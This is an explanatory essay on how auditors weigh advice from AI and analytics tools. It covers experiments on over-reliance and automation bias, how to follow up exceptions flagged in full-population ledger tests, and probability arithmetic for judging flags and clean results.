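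Averages also hide what individuals do. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies more people declined. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every auditor moved halfway toward the tool's answer, or that half ignored the tool and half copied it, which would be much more worrying.

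The weight people give advice may also depend on how far it is from their first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier findings that people give distant advice less weight, but criticizes the design of those studies. It also argues that people may use advice even when they give it no weight. For example, an auditor whose figure is close to the tool's may keep that figure but stop looking for more evidence.

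### Identical advice from different sources

When researchers vary only the source of advice, as Commerford and colleagues did with advice about management's estimates, differences in how auditors respond cannot be due to the quality of the advice.

The result can still depend on small details. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online participants to estimate the value of a house, then gave each a figure 6% below their own estimate, so that the percentage gap was the same for everyone. This advice came from either a real estate agent or an algorithm, and some participants learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000.

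Among participants who had to report the value on a loan application, the average weight without the accuracy rate was 0.58 for the agent and 0.72 for the algorithm. With the accuracy rate, it was 0.79 for the agent and 0.70 for the algorithm. Adding one sentence about accuracy reversed the order. A researcher who left that sentence out could have reported a preference for algorithms, as *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) did across several forecasting and estimation tasks.

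Both weights may also have been too low. If someone values a house at $300,000 and an adviser who is nearly always within $5,000 of the true value says $282,000, the best estimate is close to $282,000, so the best weight is close to 1. However, participants might have doubted the accuracy rate. The researchers had in fact calculated the advice from the participant's own guess.

A more informative test varies something that should not affect how much auditors rely on advice. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, in which auditors received advice from a specialist who relied on AI. Auditors who had first reflected on their weakest skills discounted the advice more, though the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were identical, according to the researchers' account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026). Auditors can have good reasons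 to weigh a person and a program differently, but reflecting on their own weaknesses does not make a specialist less accurate. At least one group must therefore have weighed the advice wrongly, though the design cannot show which.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by planting errors in a tool's output, because they then know when people should reject it. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real, with guidance that was also wrong half the time. Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes toward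 AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

In an experiment where the AI tool's guidance is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, any reliance on it is too much, because the guidance is no better than a coin toss. But no firm would knowingly keep such a tool, and an auditor who has learned to trust a tool after years of good output would do badly in the experiment. The over-reliance rate it produces is therefore a poor guide to how often auditors accept errors at work.

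Using realistic error rates creates a different problem. If 1 journal entry in 1,000 is misstated, a participant who reviews sixteen entries will almost certainly see no misstatement. The rarity of misstatements may also affect how participants behave, since *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports that an imbalance between common and rare cases affects how appropriately people rely on AI.

Planted errors are most useful when researchers report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped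 people tell good advice from bad.

Researchers can also plant errors and vary whether auditors believe a person or an AI made them. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which teachers in Greece saw the same student work with the same wrong grade, which they believed came from either a colleague or an AI. Whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient affected the results. A similar audit experiment should include errors that raise the company's profit as well as errors that lower it, because auditors might be quicker to challenge a tool when doing so pleases the client.

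### Override logs and stated trust

Firms can record when auditors accept or overrule a tool in their daily work. Such a log could cover thousands of decisions made for actual clients under real deadlines, conditions that no laboratory can offer. But the log does not show the correct answer or what the auditor thought before seeing the tool's output. If a team overrides 3% of outputs, the tool may be wrong 3% of the time or 15%, and even if the rates match, the team may have overridden the wrong outputs. The log also does not show whether an auditor checked the underlying contract before clicking "accept".

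A firm could make its log much more informative by asking auditors for a preliminary view on some items before showing them the score, and by having other staff fully test a random sample of accepted items. It could also check how often overrides on estimates move the figure back toward management's. If nearly all of them do, that would be worth investigating, though management might sometimes be right.

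It is easier to ask auditors how much they trust the tool, but their answers poorly predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An auditor who distrusts a tool may therefore still accept its output when working late.

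Interviews are better for learning why people behave as they do. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with automation bias, complacency and deskilling, and concluded that the firms were prepared to manage these risks through measures such as controlled deployment and training. This is useful evidence about firms' policies, but firms have a reason to describe themselves as prepared, and they may not know how often their staff accept bad output.

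### Experiments and real audits

Much of the general research on reliance does not involve professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI. Accounting researchers do recruit auditors, but experienced ones are hard to get. In one study, Ulla and Commerford used experienced auditors in the first experiment and business majors in the second (Gies Business, 2025).

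Small samples limit what an experiment can detect. In a study described by North Carolina State University (2025), 173 audit practitioners each worked through one of three scenarios, so that analytics they had built could be compared with analytics they had inherited. Each group had about 58 people. If half of each group accepted a planted error on average, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between two groups. The study could therefore easily miss a real difference of 10 points, which would matter a great deal across thousands of audits.

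Hypothetical cases also leave out most of the pressure auditors face. Aghazadeh and colleagues tried to add some by having participants report the house's value on a loan application, but concern about justifying the advice rose only from 3.44 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $1 for about seven minutes of work. An auditor at a real client may have to tell a finance director that reported profit is $4 million too high, then defend the tool's figure through several meetings.

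That pressure could make auditors discount a tool more than they do in experiments, because it is easier to blame the software than to keep arguing with management. A tight deadline could make them rely more on clean results, which let the team finish. An experiment without either pressure might therefore underestimate both under-reliance on a tool that contradicts management and over-reliance on one that finds nothing wrong.

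## Following up exceptions from full-population tests

A program can test 100,000 journal entries in minutes, but people have to investigate the entries it flags. In its non-authoritative guidance on audit data analytics (software that looks for patterns and anomalies in a client's data), the FRC calls the volume of outliers a common problem. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022) write in *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* that a full-population test can produce several times as many anomalies as the 25 transactions a traditional sample might contain.

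### From criteria to conclusion

The team first defines what counts as an exception. Filters built on auditors' judgment are unlikely to catch problems the auditors did not think of (*Outlier Detection in Auditing*), which is one reason to combine them with a model that looks for unusual entries. The fictional firm in the FRC's June 2025 guidance does this, setting the weights and threshold using both theory and experiments with data. The FRC (2025) said the guidance is an illustration and adds no new requirements. If a team selects every available routine, the audit file will usually list the routines without linking them to risks at the client.

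In the FRC's example, before running the test, the team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate and has the fields the tool needs, such as the time of each entry and who posted it. The choice of algorithm also affects which items are flagged. Fulcer, Gu and colleagues compared three common methods on the same customer data in *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics*. One often gave its highest scores to points in the middle of the data, while the other two usually picked points at the edges. If the file records 1,045 flags but not the tool's version, its settings or a reconciliation to the ledger, a reviewer can't tell whether another run would have produced a different list.

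Grouping the exceptions by the reason for the flag can save a lot of work, because one investigation may explain hundreds of them. To do this, the team needs to know which features of an entry caused the flag. The FRC's firm requires its tool to show them, even if that means adding techniques that estimate which inputs most influenced a neural network's result. Simpler methods can also be hard to interpret. Fulcer and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that measures how far each entry lies from its nearest neighbors, where the calculation is clear but the reason for a particular flag may not be. The usual mistake is to make a group too broad. For example, the file might give one explanation for 400 "timing differences" posted by different people to different accounts, but contain evidence for only three of them.

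The firm the FRC describes requires staff to consider why the tool flagged an entry when they decide what evidence to get. If the amount was unusual, they might check it against the contract, but if it was unusual for that person to post the entry, a contract for the right amount does little to resolve the concern. A weak investigation often leaves a column of near-identical comments, such as "routine per finance manager."

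The team may then refine the criteria and rerun the test. The danger is that the team changes the criteria because the list of exceptions is too long, and keeps only the final settings in the audit file. The FRC lets the team use its professional judgment to decide whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the last one.

Finally, the team has to conclude on the entries it did not investigate, including any flags it left unopened and everything the tool passed. In the FRC's example, wrongly described entries had made correct ones look unusual, and the team also records why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to the entries it found. Teams can easily skip this step and write "no issues noted" about the entries they opened, as if that covered the whole ledger.

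### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of the 100,000 entries in a ledger are misstated, and the tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and 1% of the correct ones. It flags 45 misstated entries and about 1,000 correct ones, and misses 5 misstatements. Only about 1 in 23 flagged entries (4.3%) is misstated, even though the tool classifies about 99% of all entries correctly, because the ledger has far more correct entries than misstated ones.

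A flag is still valuable. An entry picked at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being misstated, and a flagged entry is about 86 times as likely to be misstated. A random sample of sixty entries from the whole ledger would have only a 3% chance of including a misstatement. *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also found full-population testing more effective and efficient than sampling at identifying problematic purchase transactions. But an audit gets that benefit only if people follow up the exceptions.

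If the ledger contains 50 misstatements, an auditor who opens 20 flags at random has about a 41% chance of finding only false positives. If it contains none, all 20 flags will be false positives. Suppose the auditor initially thought these two possibilities equally likely. After finding 20 false positives, the auditor should still put the chance of 50 misstatements at 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 1), or about 29%, which is lower than the initial 50% but still too high to justify stopping.

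Auditors will often be right to find nothing, because ledgers with no misstatements are common. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, cite a study of 160 sampling applications in 51 audits, nearly 60% of which contained no misstatement. In their own experiment, 26% of the auditors had never detected a material misstatement. A tool with a 1% false-positive rate would produce a thousand false alarms on a clean ledger of 100,000 entries.

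### Finding nothing, and being marked down for it

In an experiment with practicing auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020, *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*) tested how false-positive rates and consistent rewards for skepticism affect the way auditors treat red flags from data analytic tools. Skepticism was low when the false-positive rate was higher. Consistent rewards raised it significantly overall, but not when the false-positive rate was higher, which is when auditors needed them most. The 2022 review by Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko therefore seems too hopeful in describing rewards as a way to mitigate the problem.

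Auditors can reasonably lose some interest in flags from a tool with many false positives, because each flag is weaker evidence of a misstatement. Whether they lose too much depends on how much harm a missed misstatement would do. If each flag in the ledger above takes half an hour to investigate, the team spends about twelve hours for each misstatement it finds. That time is well spent if the misstatements are $900,000 revenue entries, but not if they are $40 taxi fares.

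Following up an exception can also hurt an auditor's evaluation. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested whether superiors judged the same skeptical work differently depending on what it found. Superiors rewarded staff who found a misstatement, but gave significantly lower evaluations when the inconsistency had an innocent explanation, according to a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the penalty, and their attempt to reduce it failed. Even getting a superior's approval beforehand does not earn the auditor a reward, according to earlier research that Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite. When 22 of every 23 flags are harmless, an auditor who conscientiously follows up every flag can expect many disappointing evaluations.

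The obvious remedy is to praise auditors for doing the right work even when they find no misstatement. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this with 112 audit seniors, who were told that they were new to the client and had recently done extra work that was appropriate but found no misstatement. Half received a positive evaluation for that work and half a middling one. The seniors then analyzed a company whose sales had grown while non-financial measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen, and decided whether the sales account needed more investigation.

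The praise backfired because seniors who received it tended to see it as a better result than they could have expected, which made them less skeptical on the next task. The researchers call this a "quit while you're ahead" mentality. Although the praised seniors recognized the inconsistency, a steeper fall in the non-financial measures did not make them more likely to act, and they were less willing to tell their manager about a severe inconsistency. According to the abstract released by NC State (2021), the published version of the paper reports the same backfiring effect from three experiments.

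The seniors had no history with this supervisor and little reason to expect a second reward. Those whose own supervisors had rewarded such work were more motivated to be skeptical, though this did not cancel the effect of the one-off reward. Supervisors seem to need support too. In a survey of 127 supervisors, respondents gave better evaluations for appropriate but fruitless work if they thought their own superiors would reward them for doing so, and if they had more experience of workplaces where people consulted each other.

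A firm that praises one junior auditor for two days of fruitless follow-up may achieve very little and could even make things worse. It would have to give such praise regularly, and it would also have to reduce the false positives, as Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues recommend.

### Who receives the list

The person who investigates a flagged item often did not help design the test. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) reports that, according to practitioners, a central analytics team often runs the first test on the full population and then passes the anomalies to the audit team.

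An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that auditors are more likely to call for further work on a red flag when they helped develop the analytics than when they inherited them. The participants were senior-level auditors in the Netherlands, and all of them saw the same five charts. One chart showed measures such as employees and floor space falling sharply while sales kept growing. North Carolina State University reported that 54% of those who had helped develop the charts said more work was needed, compared with 26% of those who had inherited them. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. They studied one red flag in a chart, so the percentages may not apply to a list of a thousand entries, but a longer list seems unlikely to strengthen an auditor's sense of ownership.

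Asking specialists for help can also have a drawback. NC State (2026) reported that, in newer research by Brazel and co-authors, managers regarded seniors who had worked with data analytics specialists as more competent, yet relied less on the analytics those seniors later produced alone. The researchers worry that this will discourage people from consulting specialists. A senior who can't tell why the tool flagged 600 entries should be asking the analytics team for help.

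Budgets make this harder. For *The Data Analytics Journey* (2021), Austin, Carpenter and colleagues interviewed company managers, their audit partners and regulators, and found growing tension over fees. According to the 2022 review, managers expected analytics to make the audit cheaper, while auditors wanted to recover what they had spent on it. One auditor said of the extra work, "Unless you take something away from the audit, it is just additive." If the partner has already agreed to a lower fee because of the software, the budget will not allow for following up 1,045 exceptions.

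These interviews explain the pressure on teams better than how teams respond to it. In the 2022 review, it is still an open question whether auditors evaluate all their anomalies or only a sample.

### Investigate all, sample or re-specify

A team with 1,045 flags has several defensible options, and in the US it must consider the PCAOB's new rule on identified items when choosing among them. The table applies each option to the same ledger, under the optimistic assumption that opening a misstated entry always reveals the misstatement.

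| Response | Flags opened | Misstatements found | Misstatements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every flag | 1,045 | 45 | 5 |
| Open a random sample of 60 flags | 60 | 2.6 on average | 47.4 on average |
| Exclude a group of 620 weekend entries, 2 of them misstated | 425 | 43 | 7 |
| Raise the threshold, so that the tool catches 60% of misstatements and wrongly flags 0.2% of correct entries | 230 | 30 | 20 |

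Investigating every flag is the easiest approach to defend, and the FRC's hypothetical team does this with its high-risk entries. It works well if the list is short. At half an hour each, 1,045 flags would take about 520 hours. A team with a budget of 100 hours would have less than six minutes for each. Its file might then show a complete investigation even though the team had only glanced at each flag, and investigating sixty carefully could produce better evidence.

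Sampling the flags is reasonable if the team treats the sample as evidence about the rest. If three of the sixty are misstated, the team should estimate that about 52 of the 1,045 are, and do more work rather than just correct the three. If all sixty are clean, which has about a 7% chance here, the team can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 50 of the flags are misstated. Fifty errors of $2,000 total $100,000, which may not matter to a large company, but at $200,000 each they total $10 million.

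Sampling exceptions also returns the team to the method that the full-population test was meant to improve on, as some regulators told the IAASB they feared. Sampling is more convincing within a group of similar entries that share a likely explanation than across the whole list. How the team picks the sample may also matter in court. The 2022 review reports that mock jurors judged auditors more harshly when AI picked the exceptions to follow up.

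A team can also rank the flags by how likely each transaction is to be incorrect and investigate the most suspicious first. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (Svanberg, 2025) describes techniques for estimating that likelihood. The paper covers internal audit, where staff can return to the remaining flags next month. An external auditor has to sign an opinion, and a ranking alone does not show where it is safe to stop. If the team opens the top 200, it could take a random sample of the other 845 to check whether the ranking worked.

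### When narrowing the criteria is sound

In the last two rows of the table, re-specifying the test shortens the list, but the results are very different. Raising the threshold triples the share of flagged entries that are misstated, from 4.3% to 13%, and auditors would probably find the tool much less annoying. It also quadruples the number of misstatements the tool misses, from 5 to 20. Auditors would notice only the first change because, as Fulcer and colleagues explain, a team cannot practically check every entry that a tool treats as normal.

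They suggest comparing versions of the test more fairly by having each select the same number of entries. If one version then has more confirmed misstatements among its top 200, say, it must also miss fewer. This doesn't hold when one version selects 1,045 entries and the other 230, so a team can't justify a higher threshold just by its better hit rate.

The team has a reason to exclude the weekend entries, because the client's shops open on weekends. But suppose the shops' sales system posted 618 of the 620 automatically, and someone typed in the other two by hand, and only those two are misstated. A clean sample of 25 would be poor support for excluding the whole group, because it would have about a 92% chance of missing both. The team would do better to identify exactly what makes a weekend entry normal. If it is normal because the system posts the day's sales, the team can exclude only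 the automatic entries, after checking the shops' opening hours and confirming that staff cannot post through the same route. That leaves 427 flags, which include all 45 misstatements.

Narrowing the test becomes explaining away exceptions when only the client's word supports the reason, or when the team looks for a reason after deciding how many flags it has time to follow up. For example, the finance director might say that the controller always posts large, round adjustments at the end of the quarter, and the team might then exclude the controller's entries. The explanation may be true, but a controller who was inflating revenue could produce the same pattern. Excluding all entries for a person, account or period is particularly risky because anyone who knows about the exclusion can use it to keep entries out of the test.

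The team can check new criteria by applying them to misstatements it has already confirmed and seeing whether the test still flags them. Fulcer and colleagues choose algorithms in a similar way. Auditors first pick a small set of "obvious outliers," entries they already consider very risky, and keep only the algorithms that rank enough of these near the top. In the researchers' illustration, an algorithm that selects 100 entries has to include at least 30 of 50 obvious outliers. The auditors then remove the obvious outliers and use the remaining algorithms to look for others. The researchers acknowledge that this may make unknown problems harder to find, since it favors algorithms whose results match the auditors' judgment. Checking new criteria only against known misstatements has the same weakness.

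Good follow-up can also lengthen the list of exceptions, as it did when the FRC's team looked beyond its correct but unusual entries. In most cases, the firm's finished tool flagged about as many transactions as its previous approach, or fewer, but the FRC notes that reducing the number was not a goal of the calibration.

For the weekend entries, a workpaper could record in a few lines the number of flags before and after the change, the evidence about opening hours and automatic posting, and the result of investigating the two entries typed in by hand.

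## Deciding whether to trust a clean result

Suppose a tool matches every sales invoice of the year with an order and a delivery record and finds no exceptions. The team has nothing to follow up or dispute with the client, and it can usually move on safely because most accounts contain no material misstatement. But the tool would also report no exceptions if it had missed a material misstatement.

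### Omission and commission

A wrong clean result can lead an auditor to make an error of commission, by acting on it, or an error of omission, by missing what the tool did not flag. An auditor who has read an email in which a customer denies receiving the goods, but still accepts the tool's clean match, makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the auditor never opens the correspondence because nothing prompted them to.

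Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch because an auditor who never looked leaves only an accurate record of a test that found nothing. If the auditor had instead seen the email and ignored it, it might still be in the file, where a manager could find it and ask about it.

Clean results are also harder to check. An auditor can check a flag on a contract by opening the contract, but checking that 40,000 invoices contain no problem may require repeating much of the search. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests language models that check computer code with the help of other software, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A tool can explain a flag by pointing to the unusual account or amount, but it has much less to point to when it finds nothing.

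In 2025, ICAEW gave several generative AI models a fictional company to assess. According to ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*, one model missed that a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff might indicate weak controls. It also assumed that a long relationship with the auditor meant lower risk. Newer models might well avoid both mistakes. The article also mentions how polished the reports looked, and a reader can't tell from the polish of a list of risks whether one is missing.

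### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance that revenue is materially misstated at 10%. The tool detects 80% of such misstatements and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct accounts. In 1,000 audits like this one, revenue is misstated in 100, and the tool misses 20 of those. It also gives a clean result on 855 of the 900 correct accounts. That makes 875 clean results, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are wrong.

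If *p* is the initial chance of a misstatement, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

Chance of misstatement after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table keeps *p* at 10% and *f* at 5% and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate for this client | Clean results per 1,000 audits | Of these, misstated | Chance of misstatement |
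|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 60% | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |
| 40% | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| 5% | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |

If the tool detects only 40% of misstatements at this client, the chance that an account is misstated despite a clean result is about 6.6%, nearly three times as high. In the last row, the tool flags misstated and correct accounts equally often, so a clean result gives no evidence about whether an account is misstated.

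The false-alarm rate barely affects the chance of a misstatement after a clean result. If the rate rose from 5% to 20%, that chance would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7% for the better tool. Auditors may still come to trust a tool because it raises few alarms, although a tool that detects nothing would also raise few.

The starting chance matters here, as it did with the low score on the $900,000 entry. If the auditor learns that half the accounting department has left and raises the starting chance from 10% to 25%, a clean result from the 80% tool also leaves a 6.6% chance. A good tool at a risky client can therefore give the auditor no more assurance than a poor tool at an ordinary client.

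To get from 6.6% back to 2.3%, the team would need a second procedure that detects about 68% of the misstatements the first one missed, again with 5% false alarms. A letter from the customer might achieve that, but running another program that matches the same documents probably wouldn't, because a forged delivery note that passes one program's check is likely to pass the other's.

An auditor who cannot tell the 80% case from the 40% case has no good way to decide when to do this extra work. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) used probability to show that an aid's usefulness depends heavily on whether its user can tell when the aid, or the user working alone, is likely to be wrong. Without that ability, they found, considering the advice but not always accepting it is counterproductive. For example, if a tool is right 90%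 of the time and an auditor 80%, an auditor who tosses a coin whenever they disagree will be right 85% of the time. That is worse than always following the tool, and an auditor who relies on vague suspicion of clean results would do about as well as one who tosses the coin.

### Telling a good clean result from a poor one

The auditor first needs to know that the tool received all the data. Comparing the number and total value of the invoices with the ledger will show whether a subsidiary or the last week of December is missing, but it will not reveal transactions that the client never recorded. If a company hides $5 million of supplier bills by leaving them out of the ledger, a program can test every entry and find nothing wrong. Auditors look for unrecorded bills elsewhere, for example in payments made after the year-end. For this kind of misstatement, a clean result on the recorded entries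 barely changes the auditor's initial 10% estimate.

The tool also has to fit the client, and the fit can change from year to year, for instance if the client replaces its billing system. Raconteur, a business publication, advises auditors to review a tool's sensitivity settings and to understand how the quality of scanned documents affects the result. If last year's team lowered the sensitivity to reduce false positives, this year's team may get a clean result from a weaker test without knowing it.

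Even with complete data and a sensible fit, the auditor doesn't know the tool's detection rate. To estimate it, someone has to run the tool on data containing known misstatements and count how many it finds. The test doesn't need a huge number of misstatements. If the firm plants 20 and the tool finds 16, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but it is very unlikely to be 40%, because a tool with that rate would find 16 or more in only about one in 3,000 such tests.

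The kinds of errors planted matter more than the number. Suppose a tool finds all 16 wrong amounts among 20 planted errors but misses the other four, which are fake sales with forged documents. Its 80% detection rate would greatly overstate how well it would do for a client where the auditor's main worry is fraud. Errors planted as a test also may not show how well the tool would catch a dishonest controller who is trying to get past it.

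Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the detection rate. In the example with a 10% chance of misstatement, the tool that detects 80% of misstatements classifies 93.5% of accounts correctly, and the tool that detects 40% classifies 89.5% correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 90% correctly.

An audit team can check the data and probably the settings, but it will usually depend on the firm for the detection tests. If the firm cannot provide them, the team should treat the clean result as support for other evidence. Barr-Pulliam et al. similarly recommended to the IAASB that auditors evaluate whether technology-generated evidence should be primary or complement traditional ways of gathering evidence.

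### Do auditors overrate clean results?

The closest direct test involved no AI tool. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, asked audit seniors with about three years' experience to judge whether a fictional bank had reported its loan interest correctly. The seniors multiplied the average loan balance by the average interest rate and compared the answer with the bank's figure. This check was weak because it used only the year's opening and closing balances and combined all loan types.

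The researchers rearranged some of the quarterly figures so that the same calculation gave different results. For 29 seniors the gap was $146,200, well below the $525,000 that counted as material. For another 36 it was $792,300. Those who saw the small gap rated the strength of the evidence at 3.9 on a seven-point scale and put the chance of a material misstatement at 11%. Those who saw the large gap rated the evidence at 2.9 and put the chance at 41%.

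Everyone then repeated the work with quarterly balances for each type of loan, and this better test pointed to a material misstatement. Both groups now put the chance at 48%. When they rated the first test again, the group that had seen the small gap cut its rating from 3.9 to 2.7, while the other group barely changed its rating. The seniors evidently knew enough to recognize a weak test, but were less likely to do so when its result was clean.

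Surprise could explain part of the drop, since the second test had just contradicted the first. The researchers ran another session in which both tests came out clean. Ratings of the first test still fell, from 3.7 to 3.1, so surprise was not the whole explanation. It may have played some part in the main experiment, though, because the fall there was larger.

The strength of a test can depend on its result, although Glover and colleagues argue that it should not. With the tool that detects 40% of misstatements and has a 5% false alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a misstatement by eight, while a clean result reduces them by only about 37%. If the bank test worked similarly, the seniors' ratings look even worse, because they gave more weight to the small gap when they should have given more to the large one.

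The seniors all came from one large firm and worked alone, without a reviewer. But there is some reason to think review would not have solved the problem. A panel of the Public Oversight Board, which then oversaw the US profession, had examined real audit files. In about a fifth of the cases where auditors relied mainly on analytical procedures to test an area, the panel found the procedures too weak for the assurance required.

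Since the seniors did the calculation themselves, automation bias cannot explain why they overrated it. Glover and colleagues suspected that the seniors preferred a clean result. They asked 68 other auditors whether an auditor would rather find a significant difference or none, and 56 chose none, mostly because it meant less work. A clean result from a tool that examines a million entries is attractive for the same reason.

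### Checklists, forms and expert systems

Audit firms used structured aids long before machine learning, and researchers had similar worries about them. Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, argued that such aids may lead relatively inexperienced people to work mechanically, without getting involved in the judgment. They also investigated whether people would rely on an aid they knew left out something relevant. An auditor who knows that a risk score ignores staff departures is in that position.

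Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Auditors who had a standard checklist of risks rated the risk lower than those who did not. Separately, auditors who received a standard audit program designed less effective procedures for finding the fraud than those who started without one, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. The Journal of Accountancy has also described research in which auditors who used open-ended questions to list fraud risks themselves outperformed those who relied on a checklist.

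A checklist with nothing ticked is a kind of clean result, because it can make the reader feel that someone has already thought of everything. Asare and Wright's case was a real fraud, however, so any aid that lowered risk ratings was bound to look harmful. The same checklist might have helped auditors of an honest company avoid unnecessary work. The finding about the audit programs is more worrying, because there the auditors produced a worse plan for finding the fraud.

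A form can have a similar effect without giving any advice. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes workpapers prefilled with last year's risk ratings. Those ratings stand unless the auditor changes them, which makes the assessment less accurate for risks that have changed. With a blank form, the auditor has to choose a rating. A tool that passes an entry also creates a default, because the entry stays untested unless someone decides to test it.

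An older study, *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output* (Swinney, 1999), points in another direction. It examined auditors who used an expert system, a program built from specialists' knowledge, to evaluate loan loss reserves. They relied on the system too much overall, but more on its negative output than on its positive output. If negative output meant bad news about the reserve, as seems likely, these auditors were more willing to believe a warning than a clean result.

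Swinney's explanation is that auditors choose answers they expect their superiors to accept, and that accounting firms are conservative. This could be consistent with the bank experiment, where the clean answer meant less work. But it means auditors may not always prefer good news. A firm recently criticized for missing bad loans might well reward its staff for finding problems.

### When the tool supports the answer people want

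Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, studied what happens when a superior's preferences and an impressive tool both lead auditors toward the same conclusion. They recruited 84 external auditors to examine a client's valuation of a business unit. The client had concluded that it didn't need to write down goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies implying that the valuation was too high.

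Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers told some auditors that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been too skeptical, and told others that the partner thought they had not been skeptical enough. The researchers also described the same analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. Auditors who heard that the partner wanted less skepticism gave too much weight to evidence supporting that preference, but only when they believed the tool was more sophisticated.

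The bias also disappeared when the partner's concern was too little skepticism. This is encouraging, because a partner can give such a warning in a sentence. But it is hard to tell how much the warning helped, because every auditor heard the partner complain of either too little skepticism or too much. The call for less skepticism may have created the bias, in which case auditors might have done just as well if the partner had said nothing. Each group was also small, with 84 auditors split among four combinations of conditions.

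Koreff and Perreault describe a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature of a product spreads to others. A tool can be more advanced than competing products and still be wrong about this client's goodwill. But admiration for the tool cannot fully explain the result, because it would also have affected the auditors who heard the opposite warning. Koreff and Perreault also found that when the partner wanted less skepticism, a sophisticated tool made auditors expect a better evaluation from their supervisor for reaching the conclusion the client preferred.

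That looks more like motivated acceptance than automation bias. An auditor with automation bias would favor the tool's output whether it helped or hurt the client. An auditor who wants to agree with management would welcome a clean result from any respectable source, and a sophisticated tool is easier to cite in the file than a hunch. The same auditor could doubt a tool whose output contradicts management, which would fit Commerford and colleagues' finding that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence against management came from an AI system.

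### How strong is the evidence about auditors and AI?

Evidence of automation bias in general is extensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes findings from aviation, monitoring tasks and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It also cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. Doubting a clean result nearly always takes extra effort, so auditors may be similarly prone to accept one that is wrong.

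Auditors also answer to reviewers and inspectors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Accountability could reduce the bias in auditors if it makes them check more carefully, or increase it if, as Swinney suggests, it makes them choose whatever their superiors will accept.

The most direct evidence about auditors and automated tools is *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022). Peters found that auditors were less skeptical when they relied on work done by automated tools than when a member of the audit team had done it. The experiment concerned structured tasks, according to Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions*. Peters did not find that the loss of vigilance carried over to later tasks. Carryover would make the problem worse, because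 a clean result on revenue could also make the auditor less careful about inventory.

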